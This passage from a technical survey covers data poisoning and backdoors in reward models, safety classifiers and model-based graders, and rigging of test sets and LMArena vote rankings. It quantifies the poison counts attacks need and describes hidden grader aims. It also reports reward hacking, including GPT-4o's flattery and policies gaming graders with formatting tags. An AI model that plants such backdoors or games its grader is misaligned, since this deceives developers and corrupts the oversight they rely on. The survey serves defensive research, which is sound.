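If R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.1, the poisoned sample must be about 100 times as long as the longest clean one when there are 1,000 clean samples, and about 1,000 times as long when there are 10,000. One poisoned sample is enough in both cases, but the length it needs grows with the dataset, so clean data does help the defender.

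If clean data doesn't use the poisoned direction, τ is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, which doesn't depend on the size of the training set. This matches the one-feature model with c = 0, where the clean samples never contain the trigger.

The formula gives a length that is always enough, and much smaller lengths worked in experiments on real data. Still, an attacker can't make a sentence 100 times as extreme as others by multiplying it, as one can with a list of numbers. Peinemann and colleagues extend the proof to some neural networks under further conditions, but they don't consider whether a developer would notice the sample. Their results show that no minimum number of poisoned samples applies to every model, but not that one sample can poison a judge built on a language model.

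### Comparing the results

| Study | Victim | Goal | Poison count | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowers and colleagues | Safety classifier, Qwen3 8B | Pass harmful requests | About 32 | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| Bowers and colleagues | Safety classifier, Haiku 4.5 | Pass harmful requests | 32 for 67% success, 128 for 100% | Not reported |
| Souly and colleagues | Language models in pretraining | Write gibberish | 250 | 0.00016% in the largest model |
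| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo in fine-tuning | Switch language | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 9% |
| *SilentCall* | Qwen3-4B agent | Add a harmful command | At least 750 | Over 15% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Llama 3 8B in fine-tuning | Refuse, write a command or comply | 2 to 9 for 3% to 80% success | About 0.5% to 5% |
| Fu and colleagues | Language models trained on preference pairs | Mention a chosen name | Rose with the rate | 0.01% to 5%, with a growing effect |
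| Peinemann and colleagues | Linear models and some neural networks | Give a chosen label or value | 1 | 1 in n |

Most of the differences in this table reflect different setups rather than contradictory findings. The agent in *SilentCall* had a harder task than the safety classifiers, and the one-sample proofs allow samples that can't be reproduced in ordinary text. The figures of 250 and 750 are for different kinds of training and different goals, so neither is a general minimum.

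The results conflict on whether more clean data helps. Adding it made almost no difference to Souly and colleagues' attacks, but doubling the clean data stopped one of Muhamed and colleagues' attacks. The training method best explains the difference, because that attack failed only when the model trained on all its data at once. Developers of large judges rarely train that way, so they should assume that more clean data won't weaken a secret trigger.

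The evidence on model size also conflicts, so a developer can't infer a judge's resistance to poisoning from its number of parameters. Souly and colleagues found that larger models needed about the same number of poisoned documents as smaller ones, and argue that attacks get easier as models and their datasets grow. In Fu and colleagues' tests, larger Qwen 2.5 models were generally more vulnerable, but larger Yi models were less vulnerable.

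None of these studies varied the count and the rate of poisoned samples separately in a reward model. Rando and Tramèr's thresholds of 0.5% for a reward model and 5% for the policy it trains are rates, as is the 1% that was enough for *BadJudge*'s attack on graders. A rate measured at one dataset size is weak evidence of the rate needed at another. For reward models, a constant count is a reasonable assumption for rare triggers, but researchers still need to test it.

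### Estimating the number for a particular judge

If a trigger already appears in ordinary data, such as a subject or a company name, a developer can start by counting the samples that contain it. Suppose 240 of a safety classifier's 30,000 training samples mention a company, with 200 labelled "unsafe" and 40 "safe". In the one-feature model, an attacker needs to add 160 "safe" samples to make the two labels equally common, or 760 for an 80% chance of "safe". If the company's share of the data stays the same, both numbers double when the dataset doubles.

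This estimate is crude, because a real classifier also uses the rest of the text. It is mainly useful for finding subjects with very few samples. If only three samples mention a company, a handful of poisoned ones could determine how the classifier treats it, and adding correctly labelled examples would be an easy precaution.

Counting doesn't work for a secret phrase, because the count is always zero. The developer can plant a harmless test backdoor in copies of the judge and measure how many samples it takes for the backdoor to work. The copies should use the same base model, learning rate, batch size and number of passes as the real judge. The developer should train them on at least two dataset sizes, several times each, and keep the test data separate from the production files.

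Let k₁ be the number of poisoned samples at which half the runs acquire the backdoor with n₁ training samples, and k₂ the number with n₂. The growth exponent is

g = log(k₂/k₁) / log(n₂/n₁).

Whether poisoning succeeds depends mainly on the number of poisoned samples if g is near 0, and on their share of the training set if g is near 1. Suppose half the runs acquire the backdoor with 24 poisoned samples in a training set of 7,500, and with 36 in a set of 30,000. Then g is log(1.5)/log(4), or about 0.29. For a future training set of 300,000, the estimate is 36 × 10^0.29, or about 70 poisoned samples, compared with 36 if the count stayed constant and 360 if the rate did.

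A developer should plan for the lowest of these numbers, because the exponent comes from only two sizes and a careful attacker may choose more effective samples than those in the test. Testing more than one trigger is also worthwhile, because Fu and colleagues' results varied greatly with the trigger.

Repeated runs are essential. If a given poison count plants a backdoor in one run out of four, there is a 42% chance that none of three runs will produce one. Testing six poison counts at two dataset sizes, with five runs for each combination, takes 60 runs. In *SilentCall*, training the 4-billion-parameter model took about 25 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, so 60 similar runs would take about 25 hours. Most companies that train their own judge can afford that, although a much larger model would cost more.

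The developer can then compare this estimate with the number of samples each outsider could contribute. If 36 samples are enough to plant the backdoor and each account can add at most three, an attacker needs 12 accounts. If each account can add 100, the attacker needs only one, whether the training set has 30,000 samples or 300,000.

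## Tracing the damage from a reward model into the model it trains

In several experiments, poisoning badly damaged a reward model but barely affected the policy trained with it. The damage tends to reach the policy when the starting policy already produces the unwanted behaviour occasionally and the reward model favours that behaviour strongly enough to overcome whatever keeps the policy from changing.

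### The effect of a drift penalty

Reinforcement learning on a reward model usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, because without one the policy tends to drift into odd text that happens to score well. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy, π is the trained one, KL measures how far apart they are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

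π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Each answer y keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward r(y).

A simple case shows where this comes from. Suppose the answers to a prompt either contain a certain behaviour or don't, and the reward model gives those that do Δ extra points. If the behaviour's share of answers starts at p and ends at q, training maximises

qΔ − β[q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

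Setting the slope to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) · exp(Δ/β),

so training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by exp(Δ/β). If the behaviour starts at 1%, gains 2 points and β is 0.5, the factor is exp(4), or about 55, and the share rises to about 36%. With the same reward, a behaviour that starts at 0.01% reaches only about 0.5%.

| Extra reward (β = 0.5) | Share if it starts at 1% | Share if it starts at 0.01% |
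|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7% | 0.07% |
| 2 points | 36% | 0.5% |
| 4 points | 97% | 23% |
| 6 points | 99.9% | 94% |

Only the ratio Δ/β matters, so halving the penalty has the same effect as doubling the extra reward. A developer who lowers the penalty so that training improves the model more also makes it easier for a poisoned preference to spread.

The formula describes the policy after training has run to completion. In practice, the policy learns only from the answers it writes during training. If a behaviour appears on average once in 10,000 answers and training samples 5,000, there is about a 61% chance that it never appears and the reward model never rewards it. A backdoor can be reinforced only through answers to prompts that contain the trigger, and there may be very few of those.

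An average can also mislead because it doesn't show how a behaviour is spread across prompts. A behaviour that appears in 1% of answers overall might appear in 1% of the answers to every prompt, or in every answer to 1% of prompts. In the second case, the behaviour never appears on the other prompts, so training has nothing to amplify there.

### Selecting the best of 32 answers

Best-of-N training, in which the policy learns from the highest-scoring of its own answers, depends on the starting policy in a similar way. If a behaviour appears in 1% of answers, the chance that at least one of 32 contains it is

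1 − 0.99³² ≈ 28%.

If the reward model always prefers the behaviour, it picks such an answer for that share of prompts in one round. If the policy then copied the selected answers perfectly, the behaviour would be almost universal after a second round. A behaviour that started at 0.01% would reach 0.3% after one round, 10% after two and 96% after three. Repeated selection can therefore make a rare behaviour common, because each round builds on the last and nothing pulls the policy back to where it began.

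Real reward models don't always prefer the planted behaviour, and coming first out of 32 is much harder than winning one comparison. Assuming the scores of planted and ordinary answers follow bell curves of equal width, a planted answer that wins 80% of single comparisons would beat all 31 ordinary answers only about 22% of the time. One that wins 95% would do so about 60% of the time. Even 22% is about seven times an ordinary answer's chance of 1 in 32.

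### A backdoor that reached the reward model first

Rando and Tramèr's 2023 experiments first made clear the gap between a poisoned reward model and a poisoned policy. Their attacker was an annotator who wrote harmful prompts, added a secret trigger and marked the more harmful answer as better. They simulated this on the roughly 42,500 harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher.

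| Poison rate | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A complete reversal would turn 73% into 27%, which happened at the highest poisoning rate. At 0.5%, the reversal was about two-thirds complete, and the reward model preferred the harmful answer in only 57.5% of pairs. The larger reward model gave similar results. Seven triggers all worked, and poisoning the pairs with the most harmful answers was no more effective than poisoning random pairs.

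To test the policies, they had a clean reward model score the policies' answers to 224 prompts, with and without the trigger. They removed the trigger before scoring so only the answers could affect the result. The backdoor appeared in the policy when they poisoned 5% of the pairs, and it was stronger at 10%. It worked on harmful subjects that weren't in the poisoned data, while answers to prompts without the trigger stayed as safe as before. The two policy sizes were about equally vulnerable.

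The formula suggests part of the reason for the tenfold difference between 0.5% and 5%. When the reward model only slightly prefers harmful answers, Δ is small and the odds hardly change. The number of prompts with the trigger also matters. The policy trained on the same prompts as the reward model, and about 212 of them had the trigger at a poison rate of 0.5%, compared with about 2,100 at 5%. If the policy gave a harmful answer 1% of the time and wrote one answer per prompt, the reward model would have about two such answers to reward at 0.5% and 21 at 5%.

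A second pass of reinforcement learning made the attack succeed at a poison rate of 3%, although the backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%. The two passes contained about 2,550 prompts with the trigger, more than the single pass at 5%, so Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy sees. The attack also worked at 3% when all the poisoned prompts were about murder, but this backdoor had little effect on prompts about other harmful subjects.

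They doubted that an attacker could realistically poison 5% of a dataset. Their setup favored the attacker in some ways, since nobody checked the labels and the policy trained on the attacker's own prompts. If a developer used different prompts for reinforcement learning, the trigger might never appear during the policy's training. But their attacker couldn't tailor prompts to the target model, because the dataset already existed. They also warned that their training process was fragile and sometimes produced policies that wrote useless text.

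### Planted subjects that grew with each round

Baumgärtner and colleagues got much stronger results with a different kind of attack, which used no trigger. They tried to make the policy mention a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative tone. They tested six subjects in both tones on two datasets, for a total of 24 cases. Poisoned pairs made up 4.6% of the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and 1% of SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes.

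The table shows how often the reward models preferred a planted answer to the answer that people had originally preferred.

| Dataset and tone | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, positive | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| HH-RLHF, negative | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| SHP, positive | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| SHP, negative | 67.4% | 88.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary pairs did not change. The clean reward model for SHP already scored the planted answers higher more than half the time, perhaps because a language model had written them and the originals were Reddit comments.

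The policy had 11 billion parameters and went through three rounds of Best-of-32. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the planted mentions kept increasing and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers after the third round. By that measure, 18 of the 24 attacks worked. In ten of the twelve cases with a positive tone, the mentions appeared in at least 95% of the top-ranked answers. Negative mentions were harder to spread, and in five cases they stayed at 3% or less.

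One round of selection doubled the planted mentions in most cases. This is much slower than the rise from 1% to 28% in the earlier calculation, which assumed that the reward model always prefers the behaviour and that the policy copies it perfectly. The successful attacks would also be easy for a developer to spot, because the policy mentions the same company in nearly every answer, whatever the question.

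Success depended on both the policy and the reward model. Attacks always worked when the policy already mentioned the subject in the tone the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its answers before the first round. With one exception, attacks worked only when the reward model preferred the planted answers at least 82.8% of the time. Baumgärtner and colleagues found these thresholds by looking back at the same 24 cases, so they could well differ for other models and datasets.

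The starting policy in these experiments was also poisoned, because the researchers had added the planted answers to its fine-tuning data, where they made up 2.3% of one dataset and 5.1% of the other. The researchers then estimated what would happen if the attacker could poison the fine-tuning data but not the reward model's training data. They used a clean reward model to rank answers from the poisoned policies. It picked few answers with planted mentions from the early rounds, and picked many only when most of the available answers contained them.

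This supports getting the two training sets from different sources. But the researchers only re-ranked existing answers and didn't train a policy on the clean model's choices. They also didn't test the reverse case, a poisoned reward model with a clean starting policy, which matters more to someone protecting a reward model.

A behaviour that any policy already produces, such as writing long answers, should spread more easily from the reward model to the policy. The attack in *RLHFPoison* made a reward model only moderately more favourable to long answers, but the policy trained with that model wrote noticeably longer ones. A clean reward model scored those answers slightly higher than a normal policy's, so an average quality score would have missed the attack.

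### Poison in the starting policy

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tested the missing case on newer models, Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. The researchers poisoned the initial fine-tuning data, the preference data, or both, then counted how often the final policy complied with harmful requests containing the trigger. The last column is for the smallest Qwen model, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

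| Poisoned data | After a reward model and reinforcement learning | After direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fine-tuning only | Near 0% | 0% |
| Preference pairs only | Near 0%, even at a 5% rate | 92.8% at a 1.5% rate, 100% at 2% |
| Both | Sharp rise in the larger models, none in the smallest | 100% at rates of 0.5% and 1% |

The middle column fits the drift formula well. Poisoned fine-tuning raises the starting share of harmful answers when the trigger is present. With 2% of the refusal examples poisoned, that share exceeds 90%. A clean reward model then lowers it, because Δ is negative. A poisoned reward model on its own has almost no harmful answers to amplify, but it can preserve a backdoor already in the starting policy.

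Defenders should therefore be careful about relying on the reassuring result in the top row. Testers who found no backdoor after clean training might conclude that it was gone, although poisoned preference data in the same process would have preserved it. When the researchers put clean direct preference optimisation between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reward model, it largely removed the backdoor, and the reward model could not restore it.

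The results for the reward model alone appear to contradict Rando and Tramèr, who also included poisoned data in the initial fine-tuning but report that their attack works without it. Different starting policies probably explain the discrepancy. The newer study's initial fine-tuning data had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, so a clean model almost never complied with them. Rando and Tramèr's starting policies were trained without such a set of refusals, and their answers became much safer during reinforcement learning, which suggests that they still gave harmful answers fairly often at the start.

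The newer evidence also has a gap, because its near-zero result for reward-model poisoning came, according to a caption, from the smallest Qwen model, which resisted even the combined attack. But in a separate test on Llama 3 8B, a trigger that appeared only in the reward model's data, at a rate of 3%, also had almost no effect on the policy.

### A grader with a hidden aim

In the attacks described so far, the reward model learned from poisoned comparisons. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the source of the rewards is malicious, for example because an employee has changed the grader's instructions. They trained Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, officially to answer more briefly but secretly to favour either turkeys or the United Kingdom.

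A simple program rewarded short answers. A model-based grader added a point for praising the target, took one away for criticising it and gave nothing if the answer didn't mention it. A third reward encouraged coherent text. The researchers started with 500 ordinary training prompts and replaced some with prompts that invited the model to talk about the target.

When 25% of the prompts were replaced, the model gave shorter responses and chose the target in more than 40% of direct comparisons with an alternative, up from about 20%. It began to choose turkeys when asked to name its favourite animal in one word, but it did not begin to name the United Kingdom as its favourite country. The United Kingdom attack worked about equally well with prompts from an existing public dataset, but only when they made up half of the training set.

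The training method helps explain why the attacker needed special prompts. It generates a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the group's average. If no answer mentions turkeys, the hidden grader gives them all zero, so the model learns nothing from that grader. With eight answers per prompt, a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers will appear in about 8% of groups, and one that appears in 0.01% of answers will appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 groups.

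Once the behaviour appears, even a small hidden reward can have a large effect, because the method also divides by the spread of scores within the group. If seven answers tie and an eighth scores slightly higher, the eighth ends up about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, however small the difference. In practice, other differences between the answers would reduce this effect somewhat. Still, a defender can't assume that a weak poisoned preference will have a weak effect under this method.

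Draganov and colleagues wanted the attack to leave the model's general abilities intact so that the developer wouldn't notice it, but scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 10 to 15 points. Training for brevity may have caused some of the drop. The attack shows that a set of rewards can teach a model the official and hidden aims at once. But it used a separate grader for each aim, so it doesn't show whether poisoned training data could produce a single grader that gives such rewards.

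A policy can acquire a backdoor even when the judge scoring it is sound. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by poisoning about 2% of the training prompts, without changing the program that checked the answers.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the step at which much of the damage can stop. It starts from the drift formula, rearranged to give the reward that would have produced a given policy:

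r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so it can put this expression into the usual loss for preference pairs and train the policy directly on those pairs. A poisoned pair already contains a harmful answer, so the attacker does not have to wait for the policy to write one.

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this on the preference data that Rando and Tramèr had used. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs is enough with DPO, compared with about 4% or 5% for reinforcement learning. The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for Llama 2 7B's answers to prompts with the trigger.

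| Poison rate | Random pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Selected pairs, 2 passes | Selected pairs, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 3.43 | 4.18 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 4.32 |

The 0.5% attack depended on choosing the most influential pairs and on training for several passes. It had almost no effect after two passes, and with random pairs it had little effect even after five. To find the influential pairs, the attacker first had to train a copy of the model on the clean data. The best pairs for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for two other models, so an attacker who guessed the wrong model would lose much of the advantage.

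When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, attacking Llama 2 under DPO required a poison rate of roughly 4% to 5%, about the same as in Rando and Tramèr's experiments with a reward model. The tenfold difference between the headline figures therefore comes mostly from how the pairs were selected. Choosing the most harmful pairs hadn't helped Rando and Tramèr, and Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that training in two stages makes such selection less useful.

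*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* provides better evidence that DPO is more vulnerable, because it compared both methods on the same preference data. Randomly poisoning 1.5% of the data was enough for an attack on DPO to succeed, while poisoning 5% of a reward model's data had almost no effect. The paper also argues that an attacker does better by splitting a fixed amount of poison between fine-tuning and DPO, but its percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. Poisoning 0.5% of the 4,500 refusal examples and 1% of about 42,500 preference pairs takes roughly 450 samples, compared with about 640 for 1.5% of the pairs alone. The split attack therefore needed fewer samples than the paper's comparison suggests, which makes the result more worrying.

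Attacks without a trigger were much harder. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison about 25% of the pairs to make a model harmful in general, even when they selected the pairs carefully. A weaker drift penalty made their backdoors stronger, as the formula predicts.

A policy trained with DPO can also learn a preference without acting on it consistently, as the two policies in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* did. The paper suggests this happens because DPO trains on the relative probability of two answers. The loss falls if the attacker's answer becomes more likely, but also if the other answer becomes less likely, and in the second case the policy may write neither answer.

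The theoretical results are more mixed than the experimental ones. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* finds that DPO becomes less vulnerable relative to reinforcement learning as the attacker's target moves further from the starting policy. The proof covers simple policies and an attacker with full knowledge of the training process. Its lower bound on the number of poisoned pairs becomes meaningless when the clean dataset is large enough, so it may not apply to the datasets in these experiments.

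Yang and colleagues prove that, for the same kind of simple policy, an attacker who flips labels needs at least G/(2β) flips, where G measures how strongly the clean data pulls the policy away from the attacker's target. Larger changes generally need more flips. Because G also depends on β, the formula doesn't show that a smaller β protects the policy, which would contradict the experiments.

### Faults that spread without an attacker

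Reward models and graders can pass on accidental faults in the same way as planted ones. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Random noise largely cancels out over thousands of scores, but a consistent bias pushes the policy in the same direction. Poisoning can create such a bias.

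The best-known case in a deployed product is GPT-4o, which became too flattering after an April 2025 update in which OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings. Chatbots already produce some flattery, so it doesn't need much extra reward to spread. If, for illustration, 10% of answers were flattering, an extra half point of reward at β = 0.5 would raise the share to 23%, so a small change in the balance of rewards could become obvious to users.

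*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows the process more directly in a small experiment. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to mark its answers from 1 to 5. Even though the grader could see the correct answer, the trained model learned to get undeserved marks by adding extra brackets and formatting tags. Its marks rose sharply, but its accuracy on test problems peaked early. A drift penalty prevented the worst of this, as did a different penalty that the paper proposes.

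*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found the same pattern when a model trained on another model's judgments. The rewards rose while both the grader's verdicts and the policy's answers became less accurate. A rising reward is therefore no evidence that training is going well, with or without an attacker. The developer needs a separate measure that the reward model or grader doesn't influence.

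### Estimating the spread of a known preference

A developer who discovers an unwanted preference in a reward model can use the drift formula to estimate its effect before training a policy. Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 extra points to answers that recommend a particular company. The developer can measure this by scoring pairs of answers that differ only in the recommendation. The developer then samples 1,000 answers from the starting policy to questions where a recommendation would make sense.

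If 20 of them recommend the company, the starting share is 2%. With β = 0.5, the formula predicts an increase to about 29%. If the developer later starts another run from that policy with the same reward model, the share could rise to about 89%, because the penalty now measures drift from a policy that has already changed.

If the developer finds no recommendations in 1,000 answers, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, which the formula would raise to about 6%. The developer should also check the trained policy on the same questions, because the estimate ignores differences between prompts and assumes that training reaches its end point. These checks don't help with a secret trigger, because the developer doesn't know which prompts to sample.

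### Larger training runs

The largest policy in any of these poisoning experiments had 14 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used parts of the same preference dataset from 2022, with a fixed set of prompts and at most a few passes over the data. None tested a poisoned reward model in training at the scale leading AI companies now use.

Some differences should favour the defender. Developers often combine several reward signals, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If a poisoned reward model supplies only a quarter of the total reward, a preference worth 2 points shrinks to half a point. At β = 0.5, a behaviour that starts at 1% then rises to less than 3%, compared with 36% if the poisoned model supplied the whole reward. Extensive safety training also makes harmful answers rarer in the starting policy.

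Longer training could help the attacker, because the policy generates more answers and has more chances to produce a rare behaviour that the reward model scores highly. Many companies collect new comparisons as the policy improves. Honest annotators might then notice the planted behaviour and mark it down, but an attacker among the annotators could reward it again, this time using answers that the current policy generated. Rando and Tramèr said in 2023 that their attack might behave differently under this kind of training.

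A company can test its own process by planting a harmless preference, such as one for an unusual closing phrase, in a copy of the reward model's data, then training a reward model on that copy and a small policy with that reward model. It should test the preference both with and without a trigger, and record how often the policy uses the phrase before training and at regular points during it. If the reward model favors the phrase but the policy doesn't use it, the company can rerun the test with a weaker drift penalty or more training to see how far those settings can change before the policy picks up the phrase.

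## Checking evaluation sets, votes and model-based graders for manipulation

Most checks on a judge compare it with something the developer already trusts, such as a labelled test set, a ranking based on people's votes or another model's scores. An attacker can tamper with these as well.

| Target | What people use it for | What a corrupted version does |
|---|---|---|
| Test set for a judge | Deciding whether a reward model or safety classifier is good enough | Hides a fault, or makes a poisoned judge look better than a sound one |
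| People's votes | Ranking language models | Promotes one model or pushes down its rivals |
| Trained grader | Ranking language models without voters | Gives high marks to any answer with the trigger |

### Test sets that share a source with the training data

A test score measures how often a judge agrees with the test labels. Suppose a supplier provides 50,000 preference pairs and has reversed every label on the pairs about one company. The developer sets 1,000 pairs aside at random and trains a reward model on the rest. Any pairs about that company in the test set also have reversed labels, so a reward model that has learned the false preference is scored as correct on them. Testing on a random split therefore checks whether the model learned the supplier's labels and can't reveal that some of them are false.

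The damage from wrong test labels depends on which items are mislabeled. Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, 20 of them about one subject. A sound judge is right 95% of the time on every subject. A poisoned judge is equally accurate on the other items but wrong on all 20 of those. The table shows their expected scores when 2% of the test labels are wrong.

| Wrong test labels | Sound judge | Poisoned judge |
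|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 93.1% |
| 20, placed at random | 93.2% | 91.4% |
| 20, all on the one subject | 93.2% | 95.1% |

Random errors lower both judges' scores without changing their order. The same number of errors, all on one subject, puts the poisoned judge almost two points ahead of the sound one. The sound judge scores 93.2% in both cases, so its total score doesn't show whether the errors are random or concentrated on one subject.

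Reading the items where the judge and the test set disagree would expose the poisoning only if the judge is sound. The sound judge disagrees with 68 labels, and 19 of those are about the one subject, compared with the one or two that random errors would produce. The poisoned judge disagrees with 49 labels, none of them about that subject, so a developer who has only that judge and the matching test set would find no sign of the poisoning.

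Wrong labels are common enough to hide such an attack. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found errors even in standard test sets and warns that many datasets collected for particular applications will contain more.

Accuracy can also miss damage when the test set is intact. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 10% of the training labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points but flipped its preference on 11% of pairs. So about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. A developer can look for such changes by comparing a new judge's verdicts with the previous judge's, item by item. Retraining on clean data also changes some verdicts, so the developer needs to know how often that normally happens.

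Shared sources are hard to spot. The RewardBench team told the developers of *Skywork-Reward* (2024) that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with prompts in RewardBench, a reward-model test. RewardBench borrows prompts from older tests, which took some of them from popular training datasets. Reward models retrained without the suspect prompts did better, so the overlap had apparently not inflated the earlier scores.

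An evaluation set and a reward model's training data can get their labels from the same source even when their prompts come from different ones. GPT-4 picked the correct answers for some of RewardBench's harder chat prompts, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) takes its benchmark items from the validation splits of two public datasets, because developers normally leave those splits out of training. A reward model is therefore less likely to have memorised the answers. This does not protect against a dishonest annotator, whose labels would appear in both the training and validation splits.

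### Experiments with tampered tests

Few experiments directly study tampered tests, and neither of the two below used a test set for reward models or safety classifiers. In one scenario from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the attacker supplies both the training data and the test. The training data contains a backdoor and a shortcut to the right answer. The shortcut also works on the test, which contains no backdoor examples.

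The table shows how many points the models gained over a baseline on this rigged test. For comparison, it includes a scenario in which the attacker poisoned only the training data, not the test. Each cell gives the result for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, then for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Test | Gain on honest test | Gain on rigged test |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 2.3 and 3.6 | 36.4 and 43.8 |
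| TweetEval, sentiment of tweets | 17.4 and 20.6 | 41.9 and 46.8 |
| FalseReject, needless refusals | 37.3 and 36.4 | 29.9 and 14.8 |

The backdoors worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs containing the trigger. On the first two tasks, tampering with the test made the data look much more valuable than it was. On FalseReject, the only safety test of the three, the gains were larger on the untampered version, so this experiment doesn't show that tampering with a safety test adds much.

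A large gain on an unmanipulated test is weak evidence that the training data is clean. Both models improved by more than 36 points on the unmanipulated version of FalseReject, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, while learning to refuse at least 92% of harmless requests on the attacker's chosen subjects. The researchers ran each setting only once.

Roesner and Kohno, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), used poisoned benchmarks against self-improving coding agents, which revise their own instructions and tools to score better on a set of tasks. When the tasks rewarded insecure code, the revisions could lead an agent to write such code elsewhere, although the underlying language model never changed.

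### Votes that rank models

LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, shows visitors answers from two unnamed language models and asks which answer is better. It uses the votes to rank the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also used for reward models, but it gives each language model a single score instead of scoring each answer.

Because the formula fits all the strengths together, a vote can change the rank of a model that wasn't in the comparison. Suppose model A has beaten model C in 60 of 100 comparisons, model B has beaten C in 65 of 100, and A and B have never met. A's strength exceeds C's by log(60/40), or about 0.41, and B's exceeds C's by log(65/35), or about 0.62. Nine dishonest votes for C against B reduce B's lead over C to log(65/44), or about 0.39, which puts A first even though A received no new votes.

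In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to manipulate such rankings on a public LMArena dataset of over 100,000 votes on 55 models. They allowed up to 10,000 strategic votes or prompts, or ten extra copies of a model.

| Method | What the manipulator does | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Votes dishonestly, including on comparisons between other models | 20 places |
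| Strategic nomination | Enters copies of another model that does badly against the favoured one but well against its rivals | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Asks only the kind of question that the favoured model handles well | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both of the above | 45 places |

These are the largest rises for any model. Nomination usually moved a model one to seven places, and the combined method moved only nine models more than ten places. Models just below a group of models with similar strengths were the easiest to move, since a small increase in strength took them past several rivals.

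Fewer than 2,000 strategic votes raised a model two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so honest votes help protect a ranking, whereas clean data did little against secret triggers. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, and the same rise there might require up to 100,000 strategic votes. Its code and search rankings are closer in size to the test dataset.

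Earlier studies disagree about how many votes an attacker needs, partly because they count different things. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written with Chatbot Arena's developers, estimates roughly a thousand. In its simulation, moving a model from second to first place took 696 votes, but the attacker had to request 45,000 comparisons to find enough that included the model. Moving another from fifth to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 comparisons. Fleisig and colleagues therefore advise operators to stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting.

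That limit is less effective against someone who votes on every comparison. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this on 1.7 million past votes and improved rankings with only hundreds of new votes. Their most striking example, a rise of 15 places, came from a simulation that added about 27,000 votes.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal found in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) that models moved up to five places in the rankings when 10% of the votes were careless or dishonest. Fleisig and colleagues found shifts of up to 20 places with a similar share, probably because the manipulators in their study also voted on comparisons between other models.

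Hiding the models' names gives little protection. In the study with Chatbot Arena's developers, researchers could tell with over 95% accuracy whether a text came from a chosen model. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) picked the right image generator out of 19 about 87% of the time, without choosing the prompts.

All these attacks were simulations. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. It already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, and was adding logins.

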